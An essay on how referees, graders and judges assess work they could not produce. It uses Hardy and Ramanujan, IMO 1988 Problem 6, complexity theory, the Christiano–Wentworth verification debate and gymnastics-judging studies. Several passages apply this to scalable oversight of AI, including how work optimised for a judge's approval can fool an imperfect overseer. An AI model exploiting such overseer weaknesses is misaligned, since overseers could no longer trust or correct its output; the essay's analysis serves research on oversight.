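# Referees, Graders and Editors Who Judge Work They Could Not Have Produced

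## What it means to judge above one's own ability

People regularly judge work they could not have produced. Journal referees approve theorems they would not have found, and gymnastics judges score routines they cannot perform. Publishing, examining and prize-giving depend on these judgements, so it matters how reliable they are and why.

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust with no university education. It came with pages of formulae and almost no proofs. In the lectures he published as *Ramanujan* (1940, reprinted 1999), Hardy picked out fifteen representative formulae from Ramanujan's letters and described how he had judged them. He first looked for anything he recognised. One formula was a classical result of Laplace, another had appeared in a paper of 1907, and another resembled things he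 had proved himself. Two were definite integrals, a subject in which he was an expert, and he proved them with "a good deal more trouble" than he had expected. He wrote that three formulae on continued fractions "defeated me completely" and that he had never seen anything like them. He still concluded that they must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false.

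He was right about those three, and L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson later found the proofs. Of the other twelve, one is false, one is literally true but misleading, and the rest have held up.

Hardy was giving two verdicts, one on the author's ability and one on the truth of particular statements, and his argument from imagination supports the first much better than the second. Ramanujan had also sent him results on prime numbers, which came from the same imagination, but Hardy wrote in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921) that many of these were false and that the whole theory was what the theory of primes might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros. Hardy seems to have seen the difficulty at the time, since his reply of 8 February 1913, the opening of which appears in MacTutor's *8th February*, asked for proofs and told Ramanujan that without some of them he could not "judge properly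 of the value" of the work. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, he answered a later outline of a proof by saying that it was too incomplete for a confident opinion but had "all the appearance of being right".

Hardy's success with Ramanujan is also a selected example. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had already returned Ramanujan's papers without comment, and letters whose merit no one recognised don't become well known.

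### Two abilities

*Productive ability* is the quality of work a person can produce in a given field. *Evaluative ability* is how accurately a person can tell good work from bad, or correct from incorrect, in that field. A *judge* is anyone who assesses work, whether as referee, grader, contest judge or editor. When Hardy assessed Ramanujan's continued fractions, he had considerable evaluative ability but, by his own account, not the productive ability to match.

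The idea that the ability to judge work can differ from the ability to produce it is very old. Aristotle held in *Politics* that a householder judges a house better than its builder does, and a steersman judges a tiller better than the man who made it. But these judges have an advantage that referees lack, because they use what they judge. A householder can discover that his roof leaks without knowing any carpentry, while a false lemma can sit in a journal for years without causing anyone a problem.

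The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a related distinction in *Rethinking Expertise*. As American Scientist (2008) summarises the book, contributory expertise is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity, and interactional expertise is the ability to "talk the talk" without that skill and knowledge. By contrast, the psychologist David Dunning argues that gaps in people's own knowledge often keep them from recognising high competence or genius in others. Ehrlinger et al. (2008) cite studies in which poor performers misjudged other people's answers as well as their own. The two definitions make it possible to ask how closely the abilities go together, but they cannot answer the question.

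### Three situations

"Judging above one's own ability" covers situations that differ a great deal in what help the judge can get:

- The work exceeds this judge, but not the best people in the field.
- The work exceeds everyone, but people can still check whether it is correct.
- The work exceeds everyone, and no check is available.

The work Hardy judged was beyond him, but not beyond everyone. A judge in that position can ask a stronger colleague or wait for one, and so can a researcher who later wants to check whether the judge was right. In Hardy's case, Rogers and Watson provided that check.

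A judge can assess work beyond anyone's ability without help from a stronger colleague if there is a way to check it. Suppose a machine outputs two numbers whose product is supposed to be a certain 300-digit number. Finding them by hand may be hopeless for any person alive, but anyone patient enough can multiply them to check. Extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without having to find it is called a *certificate*, and a written proof is the most familiar example. A machine's proof of a theorem that no mathematician could have proved would also count, provided that people or a trusted program can check every step. Such a check covers only whether the proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

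If something that understood economies better than any person drew up a fifty-year economic plan, people judging the plan could not consult a better economist or run the fifty years twice. They would have to use roughly Hardy's method with the continued fractions, checking the claims they could verify and, if those held up, trusting the rest. This method can fail, as it would have with Ramanujan's work on prime numbers. He was reliable on identities but not on primes, and a judge who had tested him only on identities would have had no warning of this.

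Nearly all the historical evidence concerns work that exceeded the judge's ability but not the field's. This is partly because any work a person makes is by definition within a living person's ability, even if that person is far ahead of everyone else. Only machines, or perhaps large organisations, can produce work that no living person could have produced, and they started doing so only recently. A good record among human referees is therefore evidence about the mildest of the three situations, and extrapolating from it to the other two requires a separate argument.

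That extrapolation matters for the supervision of AI systems, whose work in some fields is approaching the top of what people can do. Researchers call the problem *scalable oversight*, which Bowman and colleagues, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), define as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. Hardy was in that position in 1913, though for AI work there may be no equivalent of Rogers or Watson to settle the matter later. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales poorly once an AI agent works outside the reviewer's expertise. Some proposals require less of each judge. In *Towards Scalable Oversight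 via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts who cannot give the right answer mark an answer as wrong instead, and the method estimates a system's accuracy from many of these "complementary labels". But *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research would generate. For now, anyone who wants to know whether people can judge such output has to reason largely from how people judge each other's work.

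### Three yardsticks

Calling a judge reliable requires a standard to measure the verdicts against. The three common standards are *agreement*, *accuracy* and the prediction of later success.

Agreement is how closely several judges' verdicts on the same work match. It is easy to measure because it requires only a second judge and no knowledge of the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot show that any judge is right. Suppose referees A and B read the same 100 proofs, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Both check the algebra carefully, but neither knows that a well-known theorem fails in a special case, and 16 of the flawed proofs apply the theorem in that case.

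| Verdicts | 80 sound proofs | 20 flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 76 | 16 |
| Only A accepts | 2 | 0 |
| Only B accepts | 2 | 1 |
| Both reject | 0 | 3 |

The referees agree on 95 proofs out of 100, but they both accept 16 of the 20 flawed ones. Of the 92 proofs that both accept, 17 per cent are flawed, so their joint approval lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly from the original 20 per cent. A third referee with the same training would not help either. Disagreement is more informative, in a way, because if two referees contradict each other on whether a proof is correct, at least one of them has made a mistake.

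Accuracy is how closely verdicts match a standard fixed independently of the judges, such as a known error. In the example, accuracy on the flawed proofs reveals the problem, since A catches only 4 of the 20 and B only 3. Accuracy over all 100 proofs would obscure it, because A is right 82 times and B 81, but a referee who accepted everything unread would be right 80 times. A stronger person can supply the standard if the work exceeds only this judge's ability. If it exceeds everyone's, only a check can supply the standard, and without a check there is no accuracy to measure.

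Even a plain question of true or false can outlast a sensible check. The false formula among Hardy's fifteen is a good example. Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ in the expansion of

1 / (1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …)

is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) · ( cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n) ).

Hardy called this claim "quite untrue" in his obituary of Ramanujan. Yet a judge who tested it on small cases would have passed it, because the expression rounds to the right coefficient for every n from 1 to 19. It first fails at n = 20, where it comes to about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, while the true coefficient is 7,336. When Hardy asked for proofs, Ramanujan urged him to verify the results instead, but verifying the first nineteen cases would not have shown whether the twentieth was correct.

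Accuracy also doesn't establish a result's worth. In his February 1913 reply to Ramanujan, which MacTutor reproduces, Hardy classed some of the results as new and interesting, but more for their "curiosity and apparent difficulty" than for their importance. The misleading formula among the fifteen is literally true but of little use, because its integral is no better an approximation than a simpler function that Edmund Landau had found in 1908.

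Editors and prize committees probably care most about whether a judge favours work that later succeeds, meaning that other people use, cite or build on it. The false formula did succeed in this sense. Its expression is a real approximation, though much less close than Ramanujan believed, and in *Ramanujan* Hardy called the claim "one of the most fruitful he ever made", since it led to all their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. A referee who rejected it would have been right that it was false but would have failed to foresee the work it led to.

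Success has other defects as a measure of a judge's verdict. It comes late and depends heavily on luck. Worse, the verdict helps cause it. Hardy's approval helped bring Ramanujan to Cambridge, so Ramanujan's work there is hardly an independent test of that approval. And if a judge rejected good work, it may have disappeared, leaving nobody able to count the rejection as a mistake.

### What the judge could have produced

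The phrase "could not have produced it" looks like a plain fact about a person. It is surprisingly hard to establish.

Hardy had not found the two integrals, but he proved them once he read the statements. Whether he "could have produced" them depends on what counts as producing. Coming up with a statement, proving one that somebody else has supplied, and following a finished proof are different tasks, and the last is usually the easiest. Hardy failed to prove the continued fractions even with the statements in front of him, so they are a much stronger example than the integrals of work he judged but could not have produced.

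The fact that a referee did not produce a paper, and very likely would not have, does not show that she could not have. If she spends two afternoons on a paper that took two years, she does not know what she would have found in that time. Or she may have had the skill but lacked one idea, and with that idea she could have written the other thirty pages herself, perhaps better.

Journal editors generally look for referees who have published good work on related topics. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) give peer review as the example of "downward discrimination" in Collins and Evans's classification of expertise, meaning judgment by people who share or exceed the expertise under review. By that definition, ordinary refereeing would not be judging above one's ability. But Physics World reports Collins's view that managers and peer reviewers must often decide in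 areas in which they have no training, and that interactional expertise lets them do so. In Physics World's *spot the physicist*, a reviewer of the two sociologists' work disagreed that this is the expertise that matters for peer review. Both descriptions probably fit some referees, but a journal's records will rarely show which one applies to a given referee.

Ramanujan's early supporters differed in mathematical ability. Gilbert Walker, who ran India's meteorological department, recognised the quality of the work although it had little in common with his own. But Walker had lectured in mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and Hardy thought him "far too good a mathematician" to miss it. He was a strong mathematician judging work outside his own area rather than above his level. R. Ramachandra Rao is a clearer example of judging above one's ability. He was a district official who loved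 mathematics but was nowhere near Hardy's level. Hardy's obituary of Ramanujan quotes an account in which Rao saw an "intellectual giant" some two years before Hardy received any letter. Rao could see that Ramanujan stood far above the people around him, but nothing suggests that he could have told the sound results about primes from the false ones. Ramanujan himself wrote that the local mathematicians could not follow him in his "higher flights".

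Researchers can better estimate whether a judge could have produced a piece of work by giving the judge the same task, with enough time, before showing them the finished work. This measures the judge's ability instead of guessing at it from a list of publications. However, the attempt also changes how the judge reads the work. Someone who has struggled with a problem for a week knows where the hard step is, and will read another person's solution more shrewdly than a referee who comes to it fresh.

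## Theoretical arguments on whether judging requires the skill to produce

Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, is a good example of work that is much easier to check than to find. It concerns positive whole numbers a and b for which ab + 1 divides a² + b². Contestants had to show that the quotient

k = (a² + b²) / (ab + 1)

is then always a perfect square. If a = 8 and b = 2, for example, it is 68/17, which is 4.

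Kelvin's *The Legendary Question Six IMO 1988* quotes Arthur Engel, a German mathematics educator, on how the problem reached the contest. None of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve it, although two of them, George and Esther Szekeres, were famous problem solvers. The committee sent it to Australia's four most renowned number theorists, who could not solve it in six hours. It then went to the jury with a double asterisk, which marked it as possibly too hard to pose, and the jury chose it after a long discussion. Eleven students gave perfect solutions.

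The official IMO results are consistent with Engel's figure. The 268 contestants earned 170 of the 1,876 possible points on the problem, and the country totals allow at most twelve perfect scores. Emanouil Atanassov and Zvezdelina Stankova both earned perfect scores, according to the IMO's page on the Bulgarian team.

### Checking the 1988 proof

The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some k which is not a perfect square does occur as the quotient, and fix that k. Of all the pairs of positive whole numbers that give it, take a pair with the smallest sum, and call the larger number a, so that a ≥ b. Multiplying out the formula for k gives

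a² − kb·a + (b² − k) = 0.

With k and b held fixed, this is a quadratic equation, and a is one of its roots. The roots of x² − px + q = 0 add up to p and multiply to q, so the other root, c, is

c = kb − a = (b² − k)/a.

The rest of the proof shows that c could replace a:

- c is a whole number, because kb − a is.
- c is not zero, because then k would equal b², which is a square.
- c is not negative. Since c is a root, c² + b² = k(cb + 1). The left side is positive, but if c were −1 or less, the right side would be zero or negative.
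- c is smaller than a, because (b² − k)/a is less than b²/a, which is at most a.

The numbers c and b therefore give the same k with a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of a and b.

For example, the numbers 30 and 8 give k = 4, and the other root is 4 × 8 − 30 = 2. Replacing 30 with 2 gives the pair 8 and 2, for which the other root is 4 × 2 − 8 = 0. The descent stops at zero, where k = b². If k were not a square, the descent could never reach zero and would have to continue forever through ever smaller positive whole numbers.

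Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this in perhaps ten minutes. The check doesn't require thinking of the other root, which was the hard part.

Checking still takes some care. In his own write-up, Kelvin does not name the larger number a at the start, so he has to treat a < b as a separate case. He claims that the other root is smaller than a in that case too. This step does not use the assumption that k is not a square, so a reader can test it on an actual pair. With a = 2 and b = 8, k is 4 and the other root is 4 × 8 − 2 = 30, which is larger than a. The step is therefore wrong, but the theorem is true, and the repair takes one line because a and b are interchangeable. A reader who already believed the theorem could easily miss the error.

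Engel's account leaves unclear whether the graders had a *reference solution*, a correct answer or marking scheme that a judge receives in advance. They probably did, because countries normally send a solution with each problem they propose. This makes the contest weaker evidence about unaided judges, since a grader with a reference solution can compare a student's work with it, unless the student uses a different method. The experts also had only six hours, so their failure does not show that they could never have solved the problem.

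### Certificates and the class NP

A student's proof of Problem 6 is what computer scientists call a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone check an answer without having to find it, and they have a theory of which questions have certificates. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses factoring a large number as an example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses sudoku, where a solver tries many candidates but a checker only has to look over the finished grid.

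*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

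Whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n lines in a fixed formal system is a question in NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. If P equaled NP, a computer could also find such proofs quickly. The common belief that P and NP differ therefore supports the idea that some proofs are much easier to check than to find.

However, problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a type of short certificate that would work for every very large sudoku with no solution. Refereeing has a similar asymmetry. A referee can prove that a paper contains an error by pointing to the line, but she has no comparable way to prove that it contains none, unless the paper is itself a complete formal proof.

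### Questioning a stronger prover

A certificate is a fixed text that the checker can only read. In an *interactive proof*, an idea from the 1980s, the checker can also ask the prover questions. The checker is an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

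In a standard illustration, a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the judge can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

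A checker can also verify a count that she could not do herself. Suppose a prover claims to have counted the ways of making a long logical formula true. With 100 true-or-false variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many for the checker to go through, and nobody knows of a short written proof that would confirm the total. Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check such a count by turning the formula into arithmetic and asking the prover about one variable at a time.

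A formula with two variables shows the method. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding g over the four combinations of x and y gives the number that make the formula true, which is 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the count is 4. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, so there are only 101 possible values.

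1. The checker asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a function of x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so he has to send a different line, such as 2x + 1.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 37. The true line gives 38 there and the false one gives 75. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 values, so the prover almost certainly now has to defend another false claim, that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 75.
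3. The checker asks for g(37, y) as a function of y. The true answer is 37 − 36y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38, so the prover has to send a false line again.
4. The checker picks a random y and works out g(37, y) herself. The false line gives the wrong value at all but at most one of the 101 possibilities.

The checker misses the lie with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent, and a prime much larger than 101 makes that probability negligible. With 100 variables, the checker needs 100 such rounds, with curves instead of lines, which is feasible.

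Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. In theory, a weak checker can therefore test a prover far more capable than herself.

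The theorem has two conditions that matter for human judges. The claim has to be formal, because the checker turns it into arithmetic and does the last calculation herself. The prover also has to answer each question before he knows the next. If he had known that the checker would pick 37, he could have sent a false line that had the correct value, 38, at that point, and she would not have caught him.

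Ordinary refereeing seldom meets either condition. A referee can send an author questions, but the claims are in prose and the author has weeks to think of a reply. Random spot checks are much weaker on prose. The false line in the example differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a random test will probably expose it. But a long proof may have one false lemma and be correct everywhere else, so a referee who reads a few pages at random will probably miss the error. Proposals for debate between AI systems borrow from this theory, but they have the same difficulty when the argument is in ordinary language.

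### Research papers leave gaps

Kontorovich (2025), a number theorist at Rutgers University, writes in *The Shape of Math To Come* that checking a mathematics paper may not be substantially easier than producing it, especially in cutting-edge research. In his field, a proof can run to scores of pages and fail because of a single wrong minus sign. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. To find the flawed one, he would have to read them all, and he might still miss it.

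This is consistent with the theory of NP, which applies to proofs with every step written out. A research paper omits steps that its author expects a specialist to supply, and the reader has to prove them. If the 1988 proof had included only the claim that c is "clearly positive", the reader would have had to find the argument about cb + 1. A referee therefore needs some ability to produce proofs, enough to fill the paper's largest gap, which is usually much easier than writing the paper. At the frontier of a subject, though, one gap may be as hard to fill as a whole theorem elsewhere is to prove, and a referee who can't fill it can't tell whether it is an omission or an error.

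Kontorovich would prefer a system that produced only ten papers a year, each with a *formal proof*, which is a proof in code that a program such as Lean checks step by step. He would still have to read the formal statement of each theorem to make sure that it was the one he wanted. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory board of the organisation behind Lean.)

He also concludes that any error rate above zero makes an AI system unusable for mathematics. This seems too strong, since mathematicians already build on a literature that they know contains errors. He answers that they have learned to judge a human paper's reliability from signs such as the quality of its exposition and its handling of edge cases, whereas 100 papers a day from one system would all look alike. That may be wrong for a particular system, whose bad papers might look different from its good ones, but someone would have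 to check a large number of them to establish this.

### The claim that the two skills are the same

If filling a gap takes productive ability, judging and producing overlap. In 1999, Dunning and another psychologist, Justin Kruger, made the stronger claim that in many fields the same skills underlie both. In grammar, one of their examples, recognising a grammatical sentence takes much the same knowledge as writing one, so someone without that knowledge will make mistakes and fail to notice them. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, calls this a "double burden" and also applies it to judgements of others.

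One study that Dunning cites suggests how this could work. First-year nursing students dressed a wound and then, with an instructor, watched a video of themselves doing it. On average the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92 per cent of the errors with gloves, but only 15 per cent of those with swabs and 24 per cent of those with cleaning solutions. They may have learned the rules for gloves but not the rules for swabs. That is a more natural explanation than vanity, which might account for some of the missed errors, since the students were judging themselves, but not for their honesty about gloves. If they didn't know the rules for swabs, they would presumably have missed the same errors in someone else's work.

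But the claim cannot hold for every kind of work. If it did, the Australian number theorists could not have marked a correct solution to Problem 6. Surely they could have, because the students' proofs contained the idea the experts had lacked. Someone who corrects grammar, however, usually sees only the sentence, with no argument for why it is grammatical. If the number theorists had received only the assertion that k is always a square, they could have tried some small cases but would have been little closer to knowing whether it was true. Kruger and Dunning's claim is therefore most plausible where a judge sees an answer without the reasons for it.

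A judge can also draw on what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which a person can acquire by spending years in conversation with practitioners. Collins did this among gravitational-wave physicists, and in a written test most of the physicists who compared his answers with a real physicist's could not tell which were his. Someone with this expertise would know which assumptions specialists distrust and what they would ask about a new result. The nursing students lacked this sort of knowledge about swabs, which a person could in principle learn without dressing wounds.

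It is less clear that such a person could judge correctness. The test with the physicists measured whether Collins sounded like a physicist, not whether he could tell a sound calculation from a flawed one. A fluent author with a bad result might fool an interactional expert as Collins fooled the physicists. Interactional expertise also depends on having practitioners to talk to, and for output beyond the best humans there would be none, except perhaps the machine that produced it.

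### Wentworth and Christiano on checking in general

AI researchers have argued about how often checking work is easier than producing it, because the answer affects whether people could safely hand research over to AI systems. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he named software, physics theories, computer chip design and theoretical computer science, where he thinks a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one.

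John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample was writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Christiano answered that a customer can refuse awkward cases. If the customer asks for a program that stops and gets one he can't assess, he can ask for another. A commenter argued more generally that, for a given yes-or-no question, checking a submission cannot be harder than finding the answer, because the checker could run the producer's method herself. This is true, but it doesn't help a judge who lacks that method or the power to run it. Another commenter gave an example in which the judge needs the producer's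 help. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard for anyone else to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors unless the producer supplies the primes.

Wentworth held that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if they faced a death sentence for missing one. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if authors faced the same penalty. Wentworth also argued that secure software is easier to write than to verify. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is very hard, but he pointed out that once somebody finds a security hole, others can easily confirm it, if necessary by watching an attack succeed. AI systems could find the holes, and people would only have to check what the systems reported.

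This reply relies on the "yes" side of the asymmetry in NP. People can confirm a flaw once someone points it out but, as another reader objected, repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never establishes that none are left. Christiano responded to such worries partly with evidence. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs with deliberately hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Wentworth thought this proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice the cases that nobody can recognise.

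Wentworth restated his position in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find defects that made his life worse and that he hadn't noticed when he bought it, such as a chair or desk that slowly gives people sore necks. He has not done this research systematically, and he concedes that testing the claim would take a lot of work. He also argued that most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he couldn't write down a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values, even if someone offered him a proof. One commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't hard in the complexity-theory sense, because it isn't a formal problem. That seems right, and it means that results like IP = PSPACE don't help with choosing one.

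Another reply to Wentworth is that many of his examples show only that checking is not *easy*, while Christiano claims that it is *easier* than producing. A buyer who overlooks a chair's bad ergonomics would still find it harder to build a better chair. Christiano is probably right about this comparison for most work that people hand to one another. But someone deciding whether to accept work needs the check to be good enough, and a judge who is much better at judging than at producing can still miss an important flaw. How much harm the missed flaw does depends on whether it will show up later and whether there will be a chance to fix it.

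### What a noisy judge can select

These arguments leave open how useful an imperfect judge is. A simple statistical model gives some idea. Suppose that the judge gives each work a score:

score = quality + error.

Quality and error are independent, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero. Measure everything in standard deviations of quality, so that quality has a spread of 1. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the errors must have a variance of 3, because

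correlation = 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5.

The scores then have a variance of 4 and a spread of 2. Since quality contributes 1 of the 4 units of variance, the best estimate of a work's quality is a quarter of its score. If one work outscores another by 2 points, it is better by half a point on average, and the other 1.5 points are error.

The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.51. The highest-scoring of 10 works therefore has an average score of 2 × 1.54 = 3.08 and an average quality of a quarter of that, 0.77. For the highest-scoring of 100 works, the average score is 5.02 and the average quality is 1.25. The works a perfect judge picked would have twice the average quality, 1.54 and 2.51.

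A judge this noisy is still well worth having, and a larger pool of works can make up for some of the noise. Choosing from 500 to 600 works, the noisy judge would select about as well as a perfect judge choosing from 10.

The same judge does far worse when the works are close in quality. If they all come from strong producers and quality has a spread of only 0.3, while the judge's errors are as large as before, the correlation falls to 0.3/√(0.09 + 3), or about 0.17.

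| Spread of quality | Correlation of score and quality | Average quality gain, best-scored of 10 | Average quality gain, best-scored of 100 | Share of a score gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3% |

A judge whose scores show a low correlation among papers that have already passed some selection might therefore still easily tell a good paper from a terrible one. But that judge is almost useless for choosing the best of the selected papers.

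Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. Averaging the scores of four such judges raises the correlation in the first row from 0.5 to about 0.76. Shared errors, such as two referees' ignorance of the same special case, do not average out. The model may also overstate how accurately judges rate the best work, because it assumes that their errors are no larger for excellent work than for poor work. If Dunning is right, these errors should grow as the work rises above the judge's own level.

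The figure of a quarter also depends on nobody trying to please the judge. *Optimisation against the judge* means producing or selecting work for the judge's approval, which favours work the judge overrates as well as work that is good. Suppose an author has ten spare hours. An hour spent checking the argument adds 0.1 to the paper's quality and so 0.1 to its score. An hour spent making the prose sound more confident adds 0.35 to the judge's error but lowers the quality by 0.05, because it hides doubts that readers should know about. The score still rises by 0.3. An author who wants a high score will therefore spend all ten hours on the prose, which raises the score by 3 points and lowers the quality by half a point. To the judge, this looks almost the same as the gain from picking the best of ten papers.

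Selection can have a similar effect even if no author intends it. Suppose that one work in 100 happens to contain something that fools the judge and adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality. In a pool of 10 works, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such work, and the average quality of the winner falls from 0.77 to 0.70. In a pool of 100, the chance is 63 per cent and the average falls from 1.25 to 0.55, so the judge would now do better to choose from 10 works than from 100.

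Christiano's remedy of sending work back is a mild form of optimisation against the judge, since each round removes the flaws the judge can see and leaves the others. He acknowledges the general danger in the same 2022 post where he called checking much easier. AI systems learn in training to maximise a score called a reward function, and he wrote that there is probably no reward function he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible.

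## Experiments comparing judges who can and cannot do the task

If judging and producing draw on the same skills, as Kruger and Dunning claim, people who can do a task should judge it better than equally trained people who cannot. Gymnastics allows a fairly direct test because judges usually know whether they can do a particular skill, and researchers can show them videos of other people doing it.

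### The beam and the vault

In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera, a sport psychologist in Cologne, asked 58 gymnastics judges to rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing one skill on the balance beam. Some of the judges could do the skill themselves. Pizzera measured how far each judge's ratings were from reference scores, which came from detailed video analysis and from expert judges who could replay the performance in slow motion. Pizzera (2015) reports in *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* that the judges who could do the skill were significantly more accurate.

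Whether a judge could do the skill explained 26 per cent of the variation in judging performance, a correlation of about 0.51. If the two groups were equal in size and accuracy followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen judge who could do the skill would have about a four in five chance of being more accurate than one who could not. That is a large effect, but 58 judges are too few to measure it precisely, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 46 per cent.

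Pizzera also checked whether general gymnastics experience, time spent watching gymnastics or judging experience improved the prediction, and none did. Taken at face value, this means being able to do the skill matters a great deal and having judged for longer hardly matters.

In 2018 she ran a similar experiment on the vault with her colleagues Möller and Plessner and got nearly the opposite result. They asked 35 judges to score 21 gymnasts. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but judges who could do the vault were no more accurate than those who could not. The ability did seem to affect how they watched. According to the review *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, judges who had done the vault looked more often at the gymnasts' legs.

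The second experiment may have been too small to find the effect. If the correlation on the vault were also 0.51, an experiment with 35 judges would fail to detect it only about one time in nine. But if the beam result was an overestimate and the true correlation is nearer 0.3, at the bottom of the plausible range, the experiment would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Chance could therefore explain why the two experiments disagree, but only if the beam effect is much weaker than it looked.

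The vault is also over very quickly. Mack (2021), in *Performing and Observing Complex Skills in Gymnastics*, cites studies of two international competitions in which judges' scores were less reliable on the vault, and suggests speed as the reason. Unreliable scores make differences between groups harder to detect, but they cannot have hidden every difference here, because the same 35 judges did differ by licence level.

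The choice of judges may be a better explanation. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* describes the participants in the beam experiment as regional judges. If they all had roughly similar training, differences in training could not explain much of the variation in their accuracy, even if training matters a lot. The vault experiment compared judges with high and low licences, so an effect of training was more likely to show.

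The beam judges also reported their own ability in a questionnaire, and nobody assigned them at random to learn the skill. Judges who can still perform the skill are probably younger and may have left competition more recently. They could have sharper eyesight or a fresher memory of what a coach would criticise, and either would help them judge even if the ability made no difference.

### Doing without judging, and judging without doing

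People who can do a skill have usually also watched it for years, which makes the two kinds of experience hard to separate. *Judging Performance in Gymnastics* (Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, 2012) compared people who had mainly one or the other. One group was 23 licensed judges, with an average of about eight years of judging experience, who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault. The other was 23 sports students who could all do one but had never judged and did not know the scoring guidelines. The paper calls these students "laypeople", which is a little misleading.

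Everyone watched three example vaults with typical scores and then scored 20 more on a scale from 0 to 8. The two groups' rankings of the vaults had a correlation of 0.87, although the students' scores were about a point lower on average. Either group would have been almost equally good at choosing a winner, but the students would have failed more gymnasts against a fixed pass mark unless somebody adjusted for their severity.

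This is evidence that the groups agreed, but it doesn't show that they were accurate, since the ranking had no independent standard. The correlation also appears to compare each group's pooled scores. Pooling 23 people's scores averages out many individual mistakes, so a single student and a single judge would probably have agreed less. Heinen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without either kind of experience, so perhaps anyone could have put these 20 vaults in roughly the right order.

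Other experiments suggest that complete outsiders do worse. Veit, in *How Does Auditory Information Influence Observers' Perception*, showed 36 people pairs of stick-figure somersaults and asked which figure stayed in the air longer. The right answers came from film measurements, so accuracy did not depend on opinion. Current gymnasts did best, ahead of a group of experienced judges and coaches, and people with no gymnastics experience did worst.

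The gymnasts' advantage may have come partly from listening. The clips included the thump of the take-off, which was naturally louder for longer flights, although Veit changed the volume in some clips. In an earlier experiment that Veit describes, judges and coaches did better than gymnasts when they had only the picture. Flight time is also just one part of a good somersault, so perceiving it well doesn't show that gymnasts would score a whole routine well.

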